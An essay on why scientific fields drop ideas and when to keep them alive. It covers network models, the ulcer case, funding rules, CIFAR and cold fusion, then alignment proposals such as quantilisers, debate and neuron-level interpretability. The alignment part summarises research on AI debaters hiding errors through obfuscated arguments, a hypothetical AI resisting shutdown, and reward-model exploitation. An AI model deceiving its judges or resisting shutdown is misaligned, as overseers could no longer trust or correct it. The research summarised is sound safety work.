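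Zollman compared a network in which every doctor sees everyone's results with a ring in which each doctor sees only two colleagues' results. The fully connected doctors agreed sooner, but the doctors in the ring more often agreed on the better treatment. An unlucky run of results reaches everyone in the connected network at once but only a few doctors in the ring, so others there keep testing B.

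Stubbornness can also protect B, because doctors with strong initial beliefs need more evidence to change their minds. But Zollman found that when the doctors were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Differences of opinion help when they are temporary. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn that ways of encouraging diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

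### The ulcer case

Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American specialist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that one of these, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. On Zollman's account, Palmer's study reached and convinced so many researchers that the field gave up on the bacterial explanation too early.

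Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested this account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The field had therefore largely dropped the bacterial idea before Palmer published, so his study could not have been the main reason.

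Radomski and colleagues describe several more likely reasons. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their experiments. One of the earlier researchers, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected tissue surgically. Cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to treat ulcers, and many doctors attributed ulcers to stress, especially during the Second World War.

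Their search covered only English-language journals, and a database had labelled many of the papers automatically, so the search may have missed some work on bacteria. But the imbalance is too large for a few missing papers to reverse. The bacterial theory of ulcers remains a good example of an idea dropped too early. Two researchers had warned before Palmer's study that his staining method was unsuitable, and he cited their paper. But the theory's history does not illustrate the harm of too much communication well, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example. Wide publicity also gives critics more chances to notice a mistake.

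### How far Zollman's result holds

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that having fewer connections between researchers helps only when learning is hard, because the two treatments are nearly equal, few people are working on them, or each round produces little data.

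With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when B worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage shrinks because unlucky results are much less likely to mislead the doctors when B is clearly better. It takes nearly a million trials to estimate a success rate near one half to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, but only about 1,500 to estimate it to within 2.5 points.

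Larger groups also learned well without restrictions. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the connected network reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring reached it every time but took 1,977 rounds, or about 165 years if each round were a month.

The criticism is convincing, but the narrow range of conditions under which Zollman's effect appears still matters for unpopular ideas. Two of those conditions are having few researchers and little new data, and both are usual when a field has nearly dropped an idea. But hiding results makes little sense when evidence is already short. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers keep testing both options, and that everyone require more data before rejecting one. Either would have been better for the ulcer researchers than hearing less about one another's work.

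All these simulations leave out much of what happens in real research. Their simulated doctors report honestly, make no technical mistakes and choose between only two treatments, whose success rates never change. Palmer's error came from a flawed method rather than bad luck, so more results from the same stain would have made the false conclusion look stronger.

### Option value and restless bandits

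An idea that isn't worth developing now may still be worth keeping available. Suppose a project costs 10 to develop, has a 20 per cent chance of working and is worth 40 if it does. Developing it now loses 2 on average, because the expected return is only 8. But if a new instrument will show next year whether the project would work, a funder who waits can pay the 10 only if it would, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6. Ignoring the year's delay, the funder should be willing to pay up to 6 to keep the project available until then. This is the project's option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

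Option value matters most when an idea's prospects can change while nobody is working on it. Mathematicians study the choice of which project to work on as a "bandit problem". In the standard version, though, a project stays exactly as it was while nobody works on it (Niño-Mora 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). For this version, John Gittins and a colleague proved that someone who can work on only one project at a time, and values early rewards more than late ones, should give each project a score based only on its own state and always work on the one with the highest score.

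If an idea stayed in the same condition while nobody worked on it, a field could safely drop it entirely and return to it later. Jacko (2005) calls this assumption unrealistic. In real research, people who know the methods retire, and new tools arrive from elsewhere, as graphics cards did for neural networks and the magnetometer did for continental drift.

In the 1980s Peter Whittle studied "restless" bandits, projects that can change even when no one works on them. He supposed that a funder is paid a subsidy for each period in which a project is left alone. The project's score is the subsidy that would make the funder indifferent between working on it and leaving it alone. A funder with enough staff for five projects then chooses the five with the highest scores.

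Whittle's method is usually not the best, but finding the best one is impractical. Twenty ideas that can each be in five conditions have about 95 trillion combinations, and mathematicians have proved that the general problem is extremely hard to solve exactly, even when nothing is random. Whittle's method also requires the probability of every change and assumes that projects change independently. But hardly anyone has measured those probabilities for dropped ideas, and one faster computer can improve the prospects of many ideas at once.

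### A rule for keeping a small group

A simpler rule covers the common case of an idea that is waiting for a missing tool, such as a faster computer or a better instrument. Low-level investment means paying for just enough staff to keep the idea usable and notice when the tool arrives. Let

- *p* be the chance in any year that the tool arrives,
- *q* the chance that the idea then works,
- *L* the number of years by which having a group ready brings the results forward,
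- *v* the value of having the working idea for one year.

The chance that the tool arrives this year and the idea then works is *p* × *q*. If both happen, the group's readiness is worth *L* × *v*. A year of upkeep therefore has an expected value of *p* × *q* × *L* × *v*, and a funder should keep funding the group if this exceeds the yearly cost.

Suppose *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.25, *L* is 5 and *v* is 40, with *v* measured in the yearly cost of one researcher. The product of the four is 1, so the funder breaks even by employing one person. The totals over the whole wait also match. At 2 per cent a year, the tool takes 50 years to arrive on average, so employing one researcher until then costs 50, and the expected benefit is 0.25 × 5 × 40 = 50.

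Preferring early benefits to late ones lowers the break-even cost only slightly, from 1 to about 0.93 at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The cost of waiting and the chance of success both extend into the future, so discounting reduces them in the same proportion. Only the five years of benefits need a further adjustment.

The estimates themselves matter far more:

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly cost |
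|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The tool has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year | 0.25 |
| The idea has a 5% chance of working | 0.2 |
| A group would save 20 years | 4 |
| A group would save 7 months | 0.12 |

The last two rows resemble real cases. Nobody returned to Polanyi's theory of adsorption for about 20 years after the main objection to it no longer held, and a single attentive person might have prevented that delay. Morley's rejections delayed geology by only about seven months, because others had the same idea. A group is most valuable when nobody else is likely to revisit the idea.

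*L* may be small even with a group ready, because other researchers also have to listen, and few listened to Amari or Werbos. The history of small groups that kept unpopular research alive is therefore better evidence about *L* than any model.

The rule also leaves out anything useful the group discovers while it waits and the chance that it builds the missing tool itself, both of which would justify spending more. But two groups waiting to solve the same problem are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because the second solution adds less than the first. Some ideas also need a minimum team. If keeping an idea usable takes three people and the break-even cost is one, the funder should stop funding the group.

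For most dropped ideas, including alignment agendas, all four numbers are guesses, and the errors multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the break-even point in the example could be anywhere from one sixteenth of a researcher to 16 researchers. A supporter and a critic could use the rule honestly and reach opposite decisions. They would at least know which of the four numbers they disagreed about.

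A funder who can't afford every group that passes should rank them by expected value divided by cost. An idea with an expected value of 2 and a cost of 0.5 then ranks above one with an expected value of 6 and a cost of 4. This favours very cheap upkeep. Paying someone to document the methods, preserve the data and spend two weeks every year checking for new tools might cost a twentieth of a full-time salary, and could save much of the time that a permanent group would save.

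## What has kept unpopular research alive

From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) gave a small group of neural network researchers about $10 million over ten years. Most computer scientists at the time thought the approach was a dead end, but several members of the group later led its revival. The programme is an obvious model for keeping an unpopular idea alive, although it is hard to show that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would have arrived much later without the programme.

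### The Canadian programme

Geoffrey Hinton had belonged to CIFAR since 1987 when he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). They wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Seung, and Hinton led the programme for ten years.

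CIFAR could do a lot with the money because it did not pay for laboratories or salaries. Members stay at their own universities, receive a relatively small amount for research and usually meet two or three times a year, according to an evaluation by the government department that helps fund CIFAR (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2017). Every five years or so, a panel of outside researchers chosen by CIFAR reviews each programme. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which uses the programme's current name, lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

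The group also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, brought 28 participants to Toronto for a week. At the 2007 school, according to CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), Hinton taught an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and other members lectured on human vision.

### How much deep learning owed to it

ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* quotes a *Toronto Star* report that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were all likely to name CIFAR, which funded them, when asked what had kept neural network research alive. They were in a good position to know, though researchers rarely understate the importance of their own funder.

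In the summer of 2009, Hinton's students trained a network to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* that it worked better than anything companies had produced in three decades. One student offered to spend a summer showing BlackBerry's makers how to use it, but they declined. The student went to Google instead, and Google built the technology into its Android phones. In 2012, Hinton and two students won the ImageNet competition.

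But CIFAR had also supported Hinton in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and neural networks still fell out of favour. In his talk slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton attributes the success of deep networks from 2009 onwards to a lot of data, a lot of computing power and a few technical tricks. CIFAR's programme helped to develop and spread the tricks, but the ImageNet photographs and the graphics cards came from elsewhere.

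Support also came from outside CIFAR. In his slides, Hinton credits NSERC, Canada's main funder of science and engineering research. And in 2011, a Swiss group outside the programme won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a deep network trained on graphics cards. Because other researchers were so close, the programme probably brought deep learning forward by a few years at most.

By 2012 CIFAR had spent roughly $8 million on the programme. If deep learning was at first worth $1 billion a year to its users, a cautious guess given that large companies were soon spending billions on it, the programme would have paid for itself if it brought the technology forward by just three days. Universities and other funders paid for most of the work, so the full cost was higher, but even at ten times the cost, the break-even point would be about a month.

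That calculation uses a success that nobody could count on in 2004. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls the programme CIFAR's most notable success. CIFAR was running 14 programmes by 2017, and judging its approach by the best of them would be another case of survivorship bias.

The government evaluation isn't a good measure of the rest. It credits CIFAR's programmes with 36 contributions to "transformative social or technical innovation" over four years, but its examples range from speech recognition to a new definition of Quebec's policy on cultural diversity. The evaluators warned that other funders had also paid for most of the projects, and that members often did the relevant work in their main jobs. This made it difficult to attribute any particular result to CIFAR.

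### When a field loses its leader

A small group is vulnerable if it depends on one person. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) measures what happens to a research area when a leading scientist dies. The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

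The number of papers in any area rises and falls anyway, so the economists needed a comparison:

1. They took each paper from the scientist's last five years on which the scientist was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory.
2. A search algorithm found papers on similar subjects, using their keywords, titles and abstracts. Each set of papers formed a narrow subfield.
3. The economists looked in the same journal and year for papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched these for the number of authors, the number of citations and the scientist's age, and built subfields around them in the same way.
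4. They compared the change in output after each death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields.

The comparison covered 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist and 31,142 that had not. After a death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent, but no more little-cited papers. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its usual questions with newer ideas and were less likely to build on the star's papers.

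Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such eminent figures. In support of this, the rise was about 13 per cent where the star had been in the more cited half of the group and about 4 per cent where the star had been in the less cited half. Most of the stars do not seem to have been blocking their rivals, since in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals.

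There is weaker evidence that the star's allies kept people out afterwards. Outsiders' output tended to grow less where the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels or received more of the subfield's funding. Many of these differences could be due to chance, and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

These findings do not show that eminent scientists suppress good ideas that their fields once dropped. The newcomers mostly brought ideas from other areas, and the study did not check whether anyone had tried and abandoned those ideas before. The newcomers also did not publish more in total, so their extra papers in one subfield replaced work they would have done in another. The study also warns against applying the results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, where many people share expensive equipment.

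For an unpopular idea, the fall among collaborators probably matters more than the rise among outsiders, because few outsiders are waiting to join. A funder who wants such an idea to survive should not rely on one leader. CIFAR's programme had several senior members at different universities, so it could probably have continued without Hinton.

### Reopening cold fusion

Steady support cannot vindicate a wrong idea. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two chemists working at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. The apparatus seemed to give off more heat than chemistry could explain. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect, and most scientists stopped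 taking it seriously.

Google later paid for a new investigation of cold fusion. The researchers wanted to find out whether the original dismissal had been premature (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, *Nature*, 2019). The group included about 30 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists at Google, three universities and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (UBC Science, *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion*, 2019). *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative* puts the cost at about $10 million, roughly what CIFAR spent on neural networks in ten years, and lists CIFAR among the institutions involved.

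After several years, the team had found no evidence of cold fusion, but it had developed better ways to measure heat from metals packed with hydrogen and published nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints.

Whether this was a good use of $10 million depends on what else the money could have funded. A cheap, clean source of energy might be worth $1 trillion, in which case a one in 100,000 chance of finding it would justify the cost. But the same argument would justify testing almost any proposed source of free energy, and no funder could afford to test them all. A funder has to compare cold fusion with other long shots, including those that have produced a repeatable result.

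The useful by-products of the cold fusion work are a weak defence of it, because the same people would probably have learned at least as much about metals and hydrogen from a project designed to study them. The negative result is a better defence. Someone who gave cold fusion a 1 per cent chance of being real, and thought the team had an even chance of detecting it if it was, should now give it about half a per cent. When a well-equipped team publishes careful failures, it also saves others from repeating the same experiments.

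One such investigation was therefore defensible, especially with a company's own money, but there is little case for another without a new reason to expect success. Thomas Schenkel, who helped lead the investigation, similarly said in the University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* that scientists should not be afraid to look again at areas they have written off, "not frivolously – but with new ideas". The team kept looking for a reproducible experiment after the *Nature* paper. Funders of such a project should agree in advance which result would end it.

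In 2004, neural networks could already read handwriting, and anyone could repeat that result, so the question was whether they would improve with more data and faster computers. Cold fusion also had loyal supporters for decades, but they had no reliable effect to improve.

### Three ways to preserve an idea

A standing group like CIFAR's is the most expensive way to keep an idea usable. A funder could instead pay someone to review the idea every year or two, or pay the original researchers to leave a thorough archive. The three approaches preserve different knowledge.

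| | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Small standing group** | Practical skill, and the ability to start work at once | Failures that nobody writes down, and sometimes an outsider's view of the idea's faults |
| **Periodic review** | An up-to-date list of obstacles and new tools | Practical skill, and small clues that only someone doing the work would notice |
| **Archive of code, data and negative results** | Exact methods, and a record of what failed | Unwritten skill, and any awareness of what has changed since |

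Skills that were never written down are the hardest to recover. A paper can state the equations of backpropagation in a page, but a newcomer also has to learn how to choose the starting weights and how to tell a network that is learning slowly from one that is broken. People learn these skills more easily by working together, as they could at CIFAR's meetings and summer schools. Azoulay and colleagues make a similar point about the life sciences, where some techniques may remain partly unwritten long after their discovery.

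After years on an idea, members of a standing group may stop asking whether the original objections to it were right, and they seldom publish their failures. CIFAR's regular outside reviews are a sensible precaution, although a panel chosen by CIFAR's critics might ask harder questions than one chosen by CIFAR.

Reviewing an abandoned idea periodically costs far less than funding continuous work on it. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a two-week review costs about $8,000, so CIFAR's $1 million a year would pay for reviews of about 130 ideas. Reviews would suit an idea like Polanyi's theory of adsorption, which needed someone to notice that the main objection no longer held. They would suit neural networks less well, because a reviewer who noticed the new graphics cards in 2008 would still have needed skilled people to use them.

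An archive also costs little money, but the researchers have to create it before they leave. A good one would include working code, raw data, the exact conditions of each failed attempt and a note of which results the researchers distrusted. Someone also has to test the code occasionally, since changes to other software can break it. Google's team spent years establishing methods for testing cold fusion. Fuller records from 1989, including every failed run, might have saved them some of that work.

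The best way to preserve an idea depends on how much of it people can write down. A proof survives well in an archive, but a difficult laboratory technique may need a permanent group. For most dropped ideas, a funder should pay for an archive first and add an annual review. A permanent group is worth its much higher cost only if the upkeep rule supports it and nobody else is maintaining the skills.

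### Choosing projects by lottery

Funders also have to choose which unpopular ideas to support, and expert panels may reject these ideas for the same reasons the field did. Some funders have therefore made part of the choice random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants by lottery since 2013, and the British Academy began a trial with small grants in 2022. In both cases, reviewers remove applications below a required standard, and the funder then draws lots among the rest.

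Suppose a panel receives 100 applications, judges 60 of them sound and can fund 20. An unfashionable proposal ranked fiftieth would have no chance in an ordinary competition, but a lottery among the 60 would give it one chance in three. A cold fusion proposal would probably not be judged sound, because the field lacks a repeatable result.

A lottery is better for starting unpopular work than for sustaining it. A group that needed to win three draws in a row, each with a one in three chance, would succeed only one time in 27. To support a group for 15 years, a funder should hold one draw and then renew the grant unless the work goes badly.

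Lotteries also make a grant's effect easier to measure. Only luck separates the winners from the eligible losers, so a difference in their later results is good evidence of what the grant did. CIFAR's evaluators could not isolate the effect of its funding. Comparing winners with losers would work best for common outcomes, such as whether people stay in the field. If only one grant in 1,000 leads to something as important as deep learning, a funder would need many thousands of grants to detect an effect on breakthroughs.

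## Alignment ideas that were dropped, and what became of them

Alignment researchers do not always agree on which of their ideas the field has dropped. On LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write, someone asked which ideas the field had "approximately" abandoned and suggested six:

- Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for its side effects.
- Safe optimisers such as quantilisers, which look for a good action instead of the best possible one.
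- Market-making, in which one AI predicts what a person will end up believing and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.
- STEM AI, which would work only on science and engineering and learn as little as possible about people.
- Microscope AI, in which researchers study a trained network to learn what it knows but never let it act.
- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats a person and a machine as partners pursuing the person's goals. Only the person knows the goals, so the machine has to infer them from what the person does.

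People who replied disputed much of the list. One agreed that researchers had largely left CIRL, but thought the idea was basically right and just hard to make robust to wrong assumptions about people. Another said market-making was no more abandoned than similar methods, since all of them are hard to get working. Opinions on microscope AI differed most. One person expected AI companies to turn to it once their next model seemed too dangerous to train. Another thought it had never gone away, because language models now write code and formal proofs that people can read. That stretches the idea, which was to extract knowledge by examining a network's internals rather than its output.

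Myopia also came up in the thread. This is the idea of rewarding an AI only for its immediate results so that it has no reason to plan far ahead. A commenter thought companies had adopted it by accident, because training is easier when each reply counts as a separate episode. Google DeepMind has also worked on it deliberately. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a DeepMind paper on using myopic training to reduce cheating over several steps.

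Some ideas on the list were never popular enough to count as dropped. Market-making, for example, had only one post. Quantilisers, debate, impact measures and the study of single neurons are better cases, because several researchers worked on each and left a record of what they tried.

### Quantilisers

An AI system that always takes the action with the highest score will exploit any mistake in the scoring. If its only goal is to make money on the stock market, it may cause a crash. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more cautious rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises:

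1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a human employee might do, weighted by how likely each is.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, for example the top 10 per cent.
4. Choose at random among these, in proportion to their original probabilities.

The top 10 per cent of actions have a total probability of 0.1, so choosing only among them makes each ten times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it can be at most ten times what it was before. If the rule chooses from the top fraction *q* instead, the limit is 1/*q* times. This limit applies even to kinds of harm that nobody thought of. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

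The cap applies to each decision separately. If a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, a system that uses the top 10 per cent each time could make it 100,000 times as likely. The method also depends entirely on the trusted distribution. Alex Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes quantilisers that start from a uniform distribution among the decision rules its general results cover. A uniform distribution gives every possible action the same starting probability, so it doesn't mark the dangerous ones as unusual.

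Some forum members called quantilisers a dead end because even a modest goal can lead to conflict. A machine built to make only a few trillion paperclips might still try to stop people from switching it off. The objection is weaker when the quantiliser samples its actions from those human employees might take, since employees would hardly ever resist a shutdown.

LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, and the first posts it lists date from 2015, 2016 and 2019. The main obstacle was practical, because in 2015 nobody had a computer model of ordinary human behaviour to sample from. Language models, which learn to imitate human writing, later provided something close.

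### The KL penalty and the missing cap

A commenter in the thread argued that companies had since revived quantilisers by accident. Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. To stop it from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities P have moved from the original model's probabilities Q:

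KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*))

The model is trained to maximise its average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The commenter pointed out that developers mostly used the penalty to prevent gibberish, not disasters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives similar reasons, including keeping models from repeating themselves or switching languages.

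Quantilisers and KL penalties both start from a trusted distribution and improve on it to a limited degree, but the KL penalty sets no fixed cap on how much a response's probability can increase. Lambert explains in lecture slides that the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(*U*/β), where *U* is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This factor grows without limit as the reward rises. A quantiliser uses only the ranking of responses, so a wildly mistaken score does no more damage than a slightly mistaken one that gives the same ranking.

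Suppose the original model gives a harmful response one time in a million, and the reward model wrongly ranks that response first. If all the other responses score about 0 and β is 1, the chance of the harmful response depends on its score.

| Score of the harmful response | With the KL penalty | Quantiliser, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.01% |
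| 20 | 99.8% | 0.01% |

A larger β would help, but choosing it requires knowing how wrong the reward model can be.

Limiting the divergence doesn't restore the cap either. A model that gives the harmful response 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a divergence of about 0.08, although the harm is 10,000 times as likely. The top-1-per-cent quantiliser has a divergence of 4.6 but makes the harm at most 100 times as likely. Divergence is an average over responses, so it can stay small even when a very rare response becomes much more likely.

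Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result by treating the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with close to zero divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. Such a policy only has to choose a response with an enormous error very occasionally. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty on divergence enough makes the model as useful as desired.

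Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that would fool one of the models. Using the most effective input 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. The failure is possible in principle, but these models showed little sign of it. However, the proof that light tails are safe assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

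The penalty is also becoming less common in some kinds of training. The textbook says most training from human feedback still used it in 2026, but *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course says many recipes for training models to reason leave it out. The commenter also warned that if each stage of training measures divergence only from the previous stage, the model can move a long way from the original in small steps.

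Best-of-N sampling more closely resembles the quantiliser. The model writes N responses and a reward model picks the best. A response can be picked only if it is among the N, so its probability of being picked is at most N times its probability under the original model. In the example above, the best of 100 would be the harmful response about 0.01 per cent of the time, the same as with the quantiliser. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment* (2024) studies an upper limit on best-of-N's divergence from the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 samples.

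Best-of-N can still select responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the risk grows with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of responses that look unusual, because reward models are least reliable on them. Researchers are therefore still working on the problem that quantilisers were meant to solve, even if few use the name.

By the test for partial vindication, the general method of improving on a trusted distribution has returned, but its guarantee has returned only in best-of-N. The original idea deserves limited credit, since developers arrived at the KL penalty for other reasons. A small group that kept working on quantilisers through the 2010s might not have sped up these methods much, but it could have warned developers earlier that the penalty does not cap how much more likely an action can become than under the trusted distribution.

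### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge could choose correctly without being able to answer the question alone.

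They supported this with a theorem and a small experiment. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take a very long time. In the experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them.

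The theorem assumes that the debaters can find any flaw. In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when debaters can't. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false, every step looks sound to the judge. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it was serious because telling a lie could take much less work than refuting it. Christiano left OpenAI the next year and turned to other approaches.

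Others continued with experiments, mostly using questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge could not:

- In 2022 a group at New York University found that a single round of written arguments did not help people answer such questions.
- In 2023 another group there let people debate over several rounds. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they talked to one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
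- In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and weaker models 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without the debates.

These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The debaters' main advantage was access to the text, and they could settle many disputes by quoting it. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2024 that debate beat having the judge answer directly when only the debaters could see a text, but gave mixed results on other tasks. These other tasks are closer to what debate was meant for, because a supervisor who can read everything may still fail to follow a difficult argument.

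In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving addressed the obfuscation problem with a scheme called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and the prover has to challenge an estimate as too high or too low. If one of 100 steps is wrong and nobody can tell which, an honest estimator can call each step 99 per cent likely and still doubt the conclusion, without having to find the mistake.

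They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater in this scheme needs about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The most important assumption is stability, which means the answer must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, and some arguments, such as long mathematical proofs, fail completely if one step is wrong.

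Debate has not been abandoned. Arb Research lists several papers about it from 2025 alone, including the prover–estimator scheme, a study of debate on controversial claims and an outline of how a developer could use debate to argue that a system is safe. Researchers had a good reason to stop working on debate after 2020, but if they had, they would have missed a partial answer that took five years to find.

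### Single neurons and learned features

The argument about neurons is the most recent and the least settled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing, and one obvious way is to find out what makes each of its neurons respond. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented this as a research programme, with image-recognition neurons as examples.

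But some neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs, and the best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Two neurons can store three concepts this way:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept A** | 1 | 0 |
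| **Concept B** | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| **Concept C** | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, the network multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. The total is 1 if the concept is present and −0.5 if one of the other two is present instead, so the network can tell them apart as long as they rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so nobody could understand it by looking at it alone.

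The first attempts to label neurons in language models had little success. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Most researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

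Sparse autoencoders had faults too. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In 2025 DeepMind's team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector apparently hidden among unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata, who helped find it, now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. He never saw another such example and knows of no other in print. He thinks the last layers of the early image model were confusing because of its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same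 size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. Many jobs that seem unrelated share a history. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

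A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a second AI could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The paper also found that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

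Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. They describe a neuron that responds to text about password cracking and to text about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the same name, John, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

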